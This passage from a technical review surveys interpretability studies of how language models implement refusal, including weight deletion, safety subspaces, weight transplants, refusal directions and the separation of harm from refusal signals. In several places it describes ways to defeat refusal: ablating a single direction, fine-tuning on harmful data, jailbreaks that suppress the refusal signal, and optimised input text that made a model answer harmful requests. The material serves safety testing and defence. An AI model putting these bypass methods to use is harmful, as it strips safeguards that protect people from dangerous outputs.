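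Freezing a part of the model that refusal depends on may not preserve refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever the product $ab$ is above 4, where $a$ is how strongly the model represents a request as harmful and $b$ is how strongly that representation leads to refusal. With $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, the product is 6 and the model refuses. Setting $b$ to 0 makes the product 0 and ends refusal, so refusal depends on $b$. But if $b$ is frozen at 3 and further training lowers $a$ to 1, the product falls to 3 and the model answers.

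Research on factual knowledge had already found that where a model stores a fact can differ from where an engineer can change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly. To locate a fact, they added noise to the name of its subject, such as "Paris", so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. Separately, they edited the weights at different layers to make the model state a falsehood.

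Editing success did not rise with the location measurement, although it should if an edit works best where the model stores the fact. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between the two was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success. The location measurement alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

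Hase and colleagues then tried other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The best match came from an edit designed to resemble the location test as closely as possible, but even then the location measurement explained only about 3% more of the variation. They concluded that the two methods are suited to different questions, not that either is wrong. They suggest that many layers could hold a given fact, but only some of them happen to.

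GPT-J is an old model and a fact is simpler than a refusal, so the result may not apply to refusal. But the freezing test fits the same pattern. Deletion identified weights that refusal depended on, but this did not predict which weights further training would have to change to undo refusal.

### Does training change safety in its own set of directions?

Some proposed defences assume that safety training changes a model's weights along a few identifiable directions, called a safety subspace. If so, an engineer could preserve safety by controlling how later training changes the weights along those directions. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights and found no subspace specific to safety.

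They began by subtracting the weights of each base model from those of its aligned version, the one trained to be helpful and harmless:

$$\Delta_A = W_A - W_0.$$

Singular value decomposition ranks the directions in this update by how much they contribute to it. If $U_k$ contains the top $k$ directions, the projection $P_k = U_kU_k^{\top}$ keeps only the part of a matrix that lies along them. Alignment training also teaches a model to be helpful, so the researchers repeated the work with models they had trained only on safe replies.

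They then trained the models further, either on mathematics problems or on harmful questions with harmful answers. For each new update $\Delta_T$, they calculated how much of it fell within the supposed safety subspace:

$$\mathcal{E}_k = \frac{\lVert P_k\Delta_T\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Delta_T\rVert_F^2}.$$

If the update were $(3, 4)$ and the subspace were the first axis, the share would be $9/25$, or 36%. As controls, the researchers used randomly selected directions from the same decomposition and directions from a random matrix.

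The share of the update that fell within the subspace was about the same for harmful training as for mathematics training, and both matched the controls. If the subspace were specific to safety, the share should have been larger for harmful training. The top directions did have somewhat more influence on behaviour, since keeping only the part of an update along them made both kinds of training more effective than keeping an equal share along random directions. Some of these differences were small. In Llama 3.2 1B, with three quarters of the directions kept, harmful training gave a harmfulness score of 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for the controls.

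In the next experiment, the researchers mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data, at 20% of the total, and removed the part of the update that lay along the top directions. Removing these supposed safety directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate to removing random directions, but it reduced accuracy in mathematics faster.

These tests depend on having chosen the right directions, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates with one another. Their overlap measure is 0 when two sets of main directions are at right angles and 1 when they span the same space. Harmful training and the reverse of alignment training both make a model less safe, so their updates should overlap most if safety has its own region. But the greatest overlap was between harmful training and mathematics training. In the models trained only on safe replies, the greatest overlap was between safety training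 and mathematics training.

In the fourth experiment, activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with activations from mathematics prompts. This is weak evidence against a refusal direction, because the test compares the spaces that the activations mainly occupy. The refusal direction is a difference between average activations, and two sets of activations can have different averages while occupying the same space, so the direction could exist without affecting this measure much. Mathematics was also the only useful task in the four experiments, and another task might overlap with safety more or less. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is not linearly separable in language models, which is a broader claim than their tests can support.

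Their findings and those from Llama-2 can both be true because the two studies measured different things. Wei and colleagues deleted weights from a finished model and observed its behaviour, while Ponkshe and colleagues examined the geometry of the changes that training makes. In the two-number example, deleting $b$ ends refusal and affects nothing else. Training could instead end refusal by lowering $a$, which the model also uses to understand requests, and that change could overlap with changes from many other kinds of training.

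The two studies also divide the weights differently. The safety-critical weights in Llama-2 are single entries scattered through each matrix, whereas a direction generally involves many entries. A scattered 3% of entries need not correspond to any small set of directions. In their most comparable measurements, both studies find that the weights most important to refusal, before any subtraction, are ones that the whole model needs.

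A tester can therefore separate refusal from other abilities fairly well by deleting weights in one fixed model. This does not justify assuming that a training run left refusal unchanged just because the run barely changed the safety-critical weights.

### Moving weights into another model

Deleting weights tests whether refusal needs them, but not whether they can produce refusal in a model that lacks it. To test that, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into one with the same architecture but no safety training, then counted refusals. They did this with two pairs of models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, each model having 7 to 8 billion weights.

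The harmful test requests were ones that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered. The harmless requests were ones that the safety-trained model wrongly refused. The table shows the largest test, which used the Qwen-based pair.

| Weights copied | Harmful requests refused (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| MLP, all layers | 61 | 33 |
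| MLP, layers 8–11 only | 13 | 1 |

Copying the MLP weights transferred far more refusal than copying the attention weights, and the same was true in smaller tests of both pairs. Size may explain part of this difference. In the Qwen-based pair, the MLPs contain about seven times as many weights as the attention layers, so copying them replaces much more of the model. Copying the MLP weights also transferred over-refusal. The researchers had selected harmless requests that were prone to refusal, so the figure of 33 is not a rate to expect in ordinary use. Still, the transplant could not add the wanted refusals without adding many unwanted ones. The Llama-based pair did better, with no over-refusals on a set of 5 requests and 3 on a set of 18.

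Refusing some harmful requests seems to require the attention and MLP weights together. The safety-trained model refused all 100 harmful requests. The attention transplant and the MLP transplant refused at most 69 different requests between them, so at least 31 got an answer from both altered models.

Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP layers into blocks of four and added them one at a time, each time choosing the block that increased refusal most. With one to seven blocks, the Qwen-based model refused 13, 29, 42, 52, 54, 64 and 61 of the harmful requests. Adding the last block reduced refusal, even though it came from the safer model. In one of the smaller tests, six blocks also did better than seven, with 24 correct refusals out of 30 instead of 19, and 9 over-refusals instead of 11. By Simon's standard the blocks are poorly separated, because the effect of each one depended on which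 others were already there. The block that lowered refusal also differed from test to test.

The block covering layers 8–11 ranked first in all six searches the researchers ran, which they take as evidence that refusal is concentrated there. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because in one search no single block produced any refusals, and in another several blocks tied, so the choice came down to which block gave more safe replies that weren't refusals. Even in the largest test, the block transferred only 13 refusals out of 100. Layers 8–11 may well matter more than others, but they are not a separate refusal module that an engineer could move from one model to another.

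### Training can spread refusal out

Researchers also find the important parts in different places depending on the method they use. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked attention heads by how much each one writes along the refusal direction. Switching off a fairly small share of the heads made four Llama and Qwen models produce many more harmful replies. The heads that mattered were mainly in the middle and upper layers, whereas an earlier method with a different criterion had placed them mostly in the early layers.

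Both could be right if different heads do different jobs. In *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), Chu, Sun and Weng describe such a division in six models. They identified detection heads by comparing prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "model", and picking the heads that attended more to the harmful word. Later in the model, they found refusal heads and "safety neurons", which write along the direction that separates refusals from helpful replies. Deleting the detection heads or the safety neurons weakened what the refusal heads wrote, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen other heads or neurons had little effect.

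Chu and colleagues also ran an interchange test, in which they processed a harmful prompt but replaced the detection heads' output with their output from the matching harmless prompt. If information about harm reached the refusal heads only through the detection heads, this swap would have closed the whole gap between the two prompts in the refusal heads' output. It closed 20–35% of the gap in five models and under 1% in Llama 3. The opposite swap, from the harmful prompt into the harmless one, closed 39–71% in the five models and 18% in Llama 3. So the detection heads influence refusal, but most of the signal in a harmful prompt reaches the refusal heads some other way, and a tester who treated the detection heads' output as the interface would miss it.

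Chu and colleagues note that they studied each model at a single point in its development and did not test whether these parts shift or reorganise under further training. Huang and colleagues have evidence that such parts can. They trained their four models further on harmful instructions paired with refusals, and switched off a random half of the attention heads during those examples so that the models could not rely on any small group of heads. They left all the heads on for ordinary instructions, to preserve the models' general ability.

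Afterwards, harmful replies increased much more gradually as the researchers switched off the most important heads. The models also gave far fewer harmful replies to jailbreaks. Their ordinary behaviour changed little. Llama-2 scored 45.6% on a test of general knowledge, down from 46.4%, and refused 81% of a demanding set of harmless requests, up from 79%. The other three models refused slightly fewer of these requests than before. The researchers compared the models with the originals, so the extra safety training may account for some of the improvement.

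Refusal was therefore concentrated in a few heads because of how the developers had trained these models, and a short round of further training removed much of that concentration. A tester who had built tests around those heads would have had to start again, and the ordinary benchmark scores would have shown almost no sign of the change. Developers also have a reason to reduce this concentration, since refusal that depends on a few parts is easier to break, but doing so makes refusal harder to isolate for testing.

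## How much of refusal passes through one direction?

Removing one direction stops most refusals of harmful requests in several open chat models. Many refusals for other reasons remain, such as when a request is incomplete or asks for something a text model cannot do. A module boundary drawn at that direction therefore leaves out part of refusal. How much it leaves out is hard to measure, because steering and ablation can both make a part of the model seem to account for more of refusal than it does.

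Suppose a model refuses whenever $h + u$ is above 4, where $h$ is how harmful a request seems and $u$ is how unanswerable it seems.

| Request | $h$ | $u$ | Total | Total without $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to build a weapon | 6 | 0 | 6 (refuses) | 0 (answers) |
| Transcribe a recording that the user never attached | 1 | 5 | 6 (refuses) | 5 (refuses) |
| Find the phone number of a person who does not exist | 2 | 4 | 6 (refuses) | 4 (answers) |

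Adding 5 to either number makes the model refuse every request, so strong steering cannot be used to distinguish the two. Removing $h$ ends the refusal in the third row, even though $u$ contributed two thirds of the total. Ablation reveals a bypass only when what remains is enough to cause a refusal by itself. The refusals that remain after ablation therefore give only a minimum estimate of how much refusal passes through other parts.

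### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues calculated a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Six kinds concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four concern requests that the model cannot properly fulfil because they are incomplete, are ambiguous, need abilities it lacks or treat it as a person. The eleventh is over-refusal. Each direction is the difference in means between 32 requests that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones.

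The researchers compared the directions in Gemma-2-9B by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6 (angles of about 53 to 66 degrees). The directions for hate speech and crime were almost the same, at 0.92, while those for over-refusal and incomplete requests were nearly at right angles, at −0.06. Overall, the safety and content directions formed one group and the "cannot fulfil" directions another. Sampling noise does not explain these differences, because directions calculated from different samples of the same kind had average similarities above 0.95. Subject matter alone does not explain them either, because each kind drew on many subjects.

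For steering, Joad and colleagues assembled 200 requests in four pools of 50.

| | Model refused before steering | Model answered before steering |
|---|---|---|
| Request calls for refusal | 50 | 50 |
| Request is harmless | 50 | 50 |

Refusal and over-refusal both start at 50%, so an intervention can raise or lower either. Steering raised both. If it had improved the model's judgment, over-refusal would have fallen. In Gemma, each of the 11 directions brought refusal to at least 92% and over-refusal to at least 93%. Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama and left both rates near 50% in Qwen.

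The researchers describe this as a single control knob. But the directions look interchangeable mainly when steering is strong, because once a model refuses nearly everything, their effects can no longer differ much. In separate runs on Gemma with weaker steering, the crime direction still made the model refuse every request, whereas the direction for incomplete requests gave 94% refusal and 47% over-refusal.

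These directions also change the reason the model gives for refusing. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for incomplete requests replied that it did not understand the question. When steered along the direction for unsupported requests, it replied that it had no body. In Gemma, all the refusals under the unsupported-requests direction cited the model's own limits. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the most common reason under the same direction, given in only 40% of replies, was that the request was unclear.

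Removing a direction separates the kinds more clearly. The table shows how often each model still refused after the researchers removed a direction derived from safety requests. Each figure comes from 47 requests.

| Kind of request | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Ambiguous | 45% | 49% | 28% |
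| Needs an ability the model lacks | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Treats the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |

Gemma had refused all these requests beforehand, so the first column shows how much its refusal fell. The researchers reused the requests for the other two models without checking that those models had refused them, so the figures for these two do not show how much refusal fell.

In Gemma, 34–45% of the refusals in the last four rows persisted without the safety direction. More than half stopped when it was removed, so the two groups of refusals share something. Some of the surviving replies may not really be refusals. The classifier tended to count requests for clarification as refusals, while human annotators disagreed about such cases. If a user asks for a summary of a text but forgets to attach it, even a model with no tendency to refuse should ask for the text.

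The result also depends heavily on the sample used to find the direction. On a broader test set, a direction from one sample of a safety dataset ended 2% of Gemma's refusals, while a direction from a differently filtered sample of the same dataset ended 76%. The second direction ended 96% of refusals on safety and content grounds but only 25% of the others. The gap between these groups was much smaller in Llama (65% and 53%) and Qwen (92% and 76%).

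### Shared features and specific ones

If the directions differ, why does steering along any of them cause refusal? Joad and colleagues looked for an answer with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

Each $d_j$ is a learned direction, or feature, and $z_j$ is its strength. Training pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few features describe any one activation. Researchers hope these features are easier to interpret than the activation's individual numbers.

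Two refusal directions can share a feature and still point in quite different ways. Suppose one is $2d_1 + 3d_2$ and the other is $2d_1 + 3d_3$, where the three features are orthogonal unit vectors. Their cosine similarity is $4/13$, or about 0.31. Steering along either strengthens $d_1$, and if $d_1$ is what leads to refusal, both will have the same effect.

The dictionary for Gemma had 16,384 features at each layer studied. For each of 11 kinds of refusal, the researchers ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. The 11 lists for layer 20 shared 893 features, and roughly 280 more appeared on only some of the lists. The researchers describe the first group as a shared core and the second as a tail of features for particular subjects or styles, such as legal disclaimers.

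The core is probably smaller than 893 features. A sparse autoencoder uses few features at any one token, so a list of 1,000 may include many that barely distinguish the two sets of requests, and these could inflate the overlap. Steering with the average of only the top 10 features for each kind gives better evidence of a shared core. It again raised refusal and over-refusal together, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

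However, the features do not provide the missing specification for a module boundary. The researchers had a language model label each feature from the requests that activated it most. The model gave one feature a label about missing input when the examples came from all the datasets, but a label about malware and publishing private information when they came from crime requests. A tester could measure that feature reliably without knowing what its value meant.

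### Many directions that control refusal

The directions so far come from averages. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead used optimisation to search for directions with the right effects: adding the direction should cause refusal, and removing it should end refusal without changing replies to harmless requests. They then extended the search from single directions to whole regions, called cones:

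$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i : \lambda_i \ge 0\right\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

The vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ have length one and are at right angles to each other. With two of them, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the cone is a quarter of the plane. It contains $(0.6, 0.8)$ but not $(-0.6, 0.8)$, which uses a negative amount of the first vector. The cone excludes negative amounts because a negative amount of one vector could work against the other. The aim is for every direction in the cone to control refusal.

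Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. As they added dimensions, the weakest sampled directions controlled refusal less well, and this happened faster in smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell markedly beyond four dimensions. The claim that every direction in a cone controls refusal is therefore approximate, and it becomes less accurate as the cone gains dimensions.

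A cone shows that the difference in means is only one of infinitely many directions that can control refusal. It does not show that refusal has several mechanisms, since all these directions could affect a single later part of the network. Even right angles do not settle the matter. If $r$ and $v$ are at right angles and $v$ has length one, removing $v$ leaves the component along $r$ unchanged:

$$r\cdot\big(x - v\,(v\cdot x)\big) = r\cdot x.$$

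This holds only at the layer where the removal happens. Suppose an activation has a component of 2 along $r$ and 3 along $v$, and the next layer adds the component along $v$ to the component along $r$. The component along $r$ then becomes 5, but it stays at 2 if a researcher removes $v$ first. Removing $v$ therefore changes the component along $r$ after the next layer, even though the two directions are at right angles.

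Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in practice. They found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction, removed each in turn, and tracked the other on 128 harmful requests. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if removing $\mu$ does not change how strongly the activations express $\lambda$ at any layer studied, and the same holds with the two reversed:

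$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda\big), \qquad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu\big).$$

Here $\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\mu)}$ is the activation at layer $l$ when $\mu$ is removed from every layer. The researchers found several directions that approximately met this criterion with each other and with the difference in means. Each new direction controlled refusal less well than the last, but still better than a random direction. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together reduced refusal further, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference in means alone.

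This is the best evidence in the study for several mechanisms, because removing a second direction should have added little if both reflected the same mechanism. However, the search discouraged interactions between directions without ruling them out, and did so only at the last token of harmful requests. It also trained all the directions towards the same target replies, which the researchers acknowledge may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. In addition, the model may not use a direction that changes refusal when a researcher intervenes on it. The researchers did find input text that weakened one of the independent directions, after which the model answered 36% of harmful requests. Text can therefore affect the direction, but this text was artificial and the search for it also aimed directly at getting an answer.

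The number of dimensions may also depend on the kind of refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that activations for over-refusals spread across more dimensions than those for refusals of harmful requests.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

A model may decline a question because it does not know the answer. If such refusals share a mechanism with safety refusals, a tester who intervenes on the refusal direction to change one kind will also change the other.

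*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four matched requests. In a set, one request might ask for the phone number of an invented person and another for that of a real private individual. The other two are controls with nearly the same wording that ask for something the model can properly provide. The researchers tested three models (Llama, Qwen and Gemma) and a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept only the sets for which all six models refused the first two requests and answered the controls.

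Subtracting the controls gave one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals. At the layer where they were most similar, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79. The researchers also split each direction into a "shared" part along the line midway between them, with a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and a remainder with a length of 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths follow from the cosine, so they add no further evidence. Even two directions at right angles would each have a "shared" part of length 0.71.

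The next test was whether a classifier trained on one kind of refusal would work on the other. With two equally common options, guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Trained on | Accuracy on knowledge requests | Accuracy on safety requests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge requests | 95–96% | 58–63% |
| Safety requests | 80–86% | 82–86% |

Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals rely more on the shared part, while knowledge refusals have a larger part specific to them. A simpler possible explanation is that a classifier does well on knowledge requests by recognising invented names, which would not help it with requests about real people.

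The researchers propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. The part specific to knowledge refusals stayed near zero through most of the network and grew sharply in the last layers. When the researchers translated the final-layer directions into words, the shared direction favoured "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure", while the difference between the two kinds of refusal separated words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy". But the gap between the two transfer results already existed in early layers. The network must therefore distinguish the two kinds well before the end, and the late growth may indicate only when it prepares the wording.

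*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) found much less overlap. In Qwen3-4B, the directions for ambiguous, unknown and harmful requests had cosine similarities of only 0.09 to 0.19. These results probably differ from those of Son and colleagues partly because the requests were different. Son and colleagues matched their two kinds of request by topic, and the topics included personal data and cybersecurity abuse, so some of their knowledge requests may also have looked unsafe. Itai and colleagues took their three kinds from unrelated datasets. They also compared directions from slightly different layers, because they chose the layer where steering worked best for each direction.

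Even with so little overlap, changing one kind of refusal affected others. Steering along the ambiguity direction changed how often the model declined unknown questions but not harmful ones, while steering along either of the other two directions affected all three kinds. In one example, the researchers asked who played an invented character in a film. The unaltered model did not recall the character, but after they subtracted the safety direction, it named an actress who does not exist. Weakening this direction to study safety refusals may therefore also make the model invent facts, which a test that scores only harmful requests would miss.

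Knowledge refusals can also result from the absence of a signal, which a search for a trigger would not reveal. Itai and colleagues cite *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced a default refusal circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for familiar people and things suppress this circuit, and when they are active by mistake, the model makes up an answer. To test such a mechanism, a tester would have to check what normally turns refusal off.

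### One control or one mechanism?

These results could mean that refusal is a single mechanism and that the different directions mostly affect how the model words its reply. They could also mean that several mechanisms lead to refusal and that many interventions can push the model past the same threshold.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest support for the first reading in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They asked how many directions it takes to cause and suppress refusal reliably. One was enough for safety refusals in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and adding more, up to five, brought little improvement. The result was the same when they instructed the model to refuse harmful requests.

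One direction did not account for refusal when the model was instructed to refuse everything, since removing the safety directions had little effect. The researchers also calculated directions for this general kind of refusal by comparing replies that refused harmless requests with replies that answered them. Removing five of these had little effect in Llama, and in Qwen it reduced refusal but made many replies incoherent. Part of the contrast between the two kinds of direction may come from the method, since the safety directions were calculated from requests and the general ones from completed replies. The result for the safety directions does not depend on that comparison, so an instruction to refuse everything can evidently produce refusals without them.

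The second reading fits the evidence better. In the $h + u$ example, a single direction is enough to force refusal even though refusal has two separate causes by design, so control through one direction is not evidence against several mechanisms. Some refusals survive the removal of the safety direction, and directions that barely overlap interact with each other. Both findings count against a single mechanism. Intervening on the safety direction is still useful when a tester wants to force a refusal or suppress one based on harm. But a low value along it does not mean that the model will answer. The request may be incomplete, or a developer may have told the model to refuse, and a test at that boundary would record neither cause.

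## What does the refusal decision read, and when is it made?

In the online shop, the payment check receives a risk score and then decides, so a tester knows what to replace and when. Refusal has no fixed input or timing. Chat models represent harm and refusal partly separately, so a tester can sometimes tell whether a model missed the harm or recognised it and failed to refuse. But the other inputs to refusal differ between models. The decision can form in the middle layers, while the model writes its reply, or during written reasoning.

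### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a model's activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens that close the user's turn. The model has processed the full request by both tokens, so any difference in activations reflects what it does with the request in between.

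The usual calculation of the refusal direction cannot separate harm from refusal, so Zhao and colleagues looked at the model's mistakes. They checked whether the activations for each kind of mistake were closer to those for refused harmful requests or to those for answered harmless ones.

| Kind of mistake | Closer group at the end of the request | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
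| Harmful request, answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless request, refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations group by harmfulness at the last token of the request, regardless of what the model does next, and by whether the model refuses at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 2, a harm direction calculated at the end of the request had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction.

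Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering cannot show that the two do different jobs. The researchers designed a "reply inversion" test in which a harmful request calls for a "yes". They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. These are the examples that Zhao and colleagues give:

| Request | Without steering | Harm direction | Refusal direction added |
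|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harm direction changes the model's judgment of the request, while the refusal direction mostly triggers words of refusal. The first row alone would not establish this, because the refusal direction might leave the judgment unchanged or might make "No" more likely. The second row favours the explanation that it makes "No" more likely, since it is hard to see why a push towards refusal would make a bomb seem harmless. Under a forum post on the work, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader asked what "refusal" meant in this test. The researchers confirmed that it meant answering "No", and accepted that the direction may produce refusal words without representing a decision to decline.

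The steering test may also be less reliable than it looks. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) first found that steering along the harm direction reversed 23% of replies in Llama-3.1-8B. A later run compared it with random directions of equal strength. This time the harm direction reversed no replies and pushed them all towards "safe", while some random directions reversed most of the borderline replies. A count of reversed replies is therefore weak evidence of what a direction represents unless random directions have much less effect. Reblitz-Richardson did not repeat this control on Qwen2.5-14B, where the harm direction had reversed 33% of replies. The grouping of mistakes is better evidence that the two signals differ, because it involves no steering.

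### When the signals disagree

When a model answers a harmful request, a low harm signal means it failed to recognise the harm, and a high one means it recognised the harm but did not act on it. According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), the first fault requires more or better safety data, and the second requires repairing the link between recognition and refusal. Refusal rates do not distinguish these faults. The researchers tried to distinguish them with a probe but withdrew the result because the probe was not reliable enough on their unusual prompts.

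Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed high, so the model did not refuse requests it still represented as harmful. They also found the reverse, where a model refused a request that its activations placed among the harmless ones. A tester who saw only that refusal might try to correct the model's representation of harm, which was already right.

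*What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a small medical study, shows the same gap in time. It translates a model's internal state into words as the model reads a request and writes a reply. Safety concerns appeared in these descriptions during reading for 11 of 14 unsafe requests that the model refused and for none of 20 harmless ones. Refusal language appeared during reading for only 5 of the 14, but for all 14 once the model began its reply. For another 6 unsafe requests, the same concerns appeared without any sign of refusal, and the model complied.

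Further training may also change the harm signal less than it changes refusal. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests, refusal changed but the harm signal hardly did. They also used the harm signal as a detector. On one class of jailbreaks against Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. However, harm directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did, so a tester who relies on one harm direction may miss some kinds of harm.

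The layer matters too. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the harm and refusal directions throughout the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The directions were most alike around layer 12 and nearly at right angles by layer 27. A tester can therefore tell harm from refusal most easily in the late layers, but the refusal decision may already have been made by then. Chua and colleagues also found that the harm signal can be low at the end of a harmful prompt and then rise while the model writes the harmful reply.

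Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found that the harm and refusal directions were nearly at right angles at every layer of Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. The absolute cosine similarity was at most 0.10. They calculated the refusal direction from refused and answered replies instead of from requests, which may explain part of the difference from Llama. The harm direction still influenced refusal. Adding it as the model generated each token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless requests. Adding a random direction made it refuse about 13% of those harmful requests.

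Adding the harm direction during a single pass through the network had no such effect. It made refusal words more likely for a couple of layers, but the increase disappeared by the output. In this model, refusal builds up over many tokens, so a tester who replaced the harm signal in only one pass would wrongly conclude that refusal does not depend on it.

### Copying moral content between matched requests

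Harm is only one part of what a model represents about right and wrong. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson asked whether refusal also depends on the other parts. The main experiment used Ai2's OLMo-3-7B, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training.

Those versions suggest that moral content and refusal have different origins. Reblitz-Richardson calculated a moral subspace, a small set of directions separating morally loaded text from neutral text. By the end of pretraining, when the model has learned from general text but not from examples of good chat behaviour, its moral direction had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with its fully trained form. Chat training then rotated it by about 40 degrees, after which it hardly changed. The refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 with the closest equivalent in the base model. Although this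 is about twice the similarity expected by chance, it suggests that chat training built most of the refusal direction.

The token just before the reply, where researchers usually measure refusal, also looks like a narrow interface. Reblitz-Richardson measured its width by the participation ratio,

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is how much the activations vary along the $i$-th of their main directions. If two directions each have a variance of 4, the ratio is $64/32 = 2$. If the variances are 9 and 1, it is $100/82$, or about 1.2, because one direction accounts for nearly all the variation. Activations contain thousands of numbers, but in four models the ratio at this token was only 8.6 to 14.7. At tokens within the request, it was 2.6 to 9.4 times as high in the three models compared.

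A narrow interface is convenient for a tester, but it made simple measurements misleading. At this token in OLMo, even directions known to be moral overlapped with the moral subspace no more than random directions could. A small overlap between refusal and morality would therefore not have shown whether the two are related, so Reblitz-Richardson used an interchange test instead.

The test starts from matched requests that call for opposite moral judgments, such as planning to embezzle an employer's money and planning to manage it honestly. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the activations for the two requests, copying everything replaces $x_A$ with $x_B$. A restricted copy transfers only the difference that lies along $k$ chosen directions:

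$$x' = x_A + P_k\,(x_B - x_A).$$

Here $P_k$ keeps the part of the difference along those directions. The transfer is the change the restricted copy causes, divided by the change a full copy causes.

Suppose $x_A = (1, 2)$ and $x_B = (5, 4)$, and refusal depends on the first number plus three times the second. A full copy of $x_B$ into $x_A$ raises that total from 7 to 17. A restricted copy of only the first number gives $(5, 2)$ and a total of 11. The restricted copy causes 4 of the 10 points of change, a transfer of 0.4. The other 0.6 comes from the second number, which the tester did not copy.

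Reblitz-Richardson copied 1, 3, 8 and then 16 moral directions, and after each copy measured how far the activations moved along the refusal direction and along a similar direction for moral judgment.

| Moral directions copied | Transfer to moral judgment | Transfer to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying random directions had almost no effect on judgment or refusal. Transfer to judgment kept rising as more directions were copied, so the added directions did contain moral information that the model uses. Transfer to refusal levelled off after three directions, near the 0.33 that Reblitz-Richardson obtained by copying a single harm direction. The paper concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on a perception of harm and makes little use of the model's wider moral understanding.

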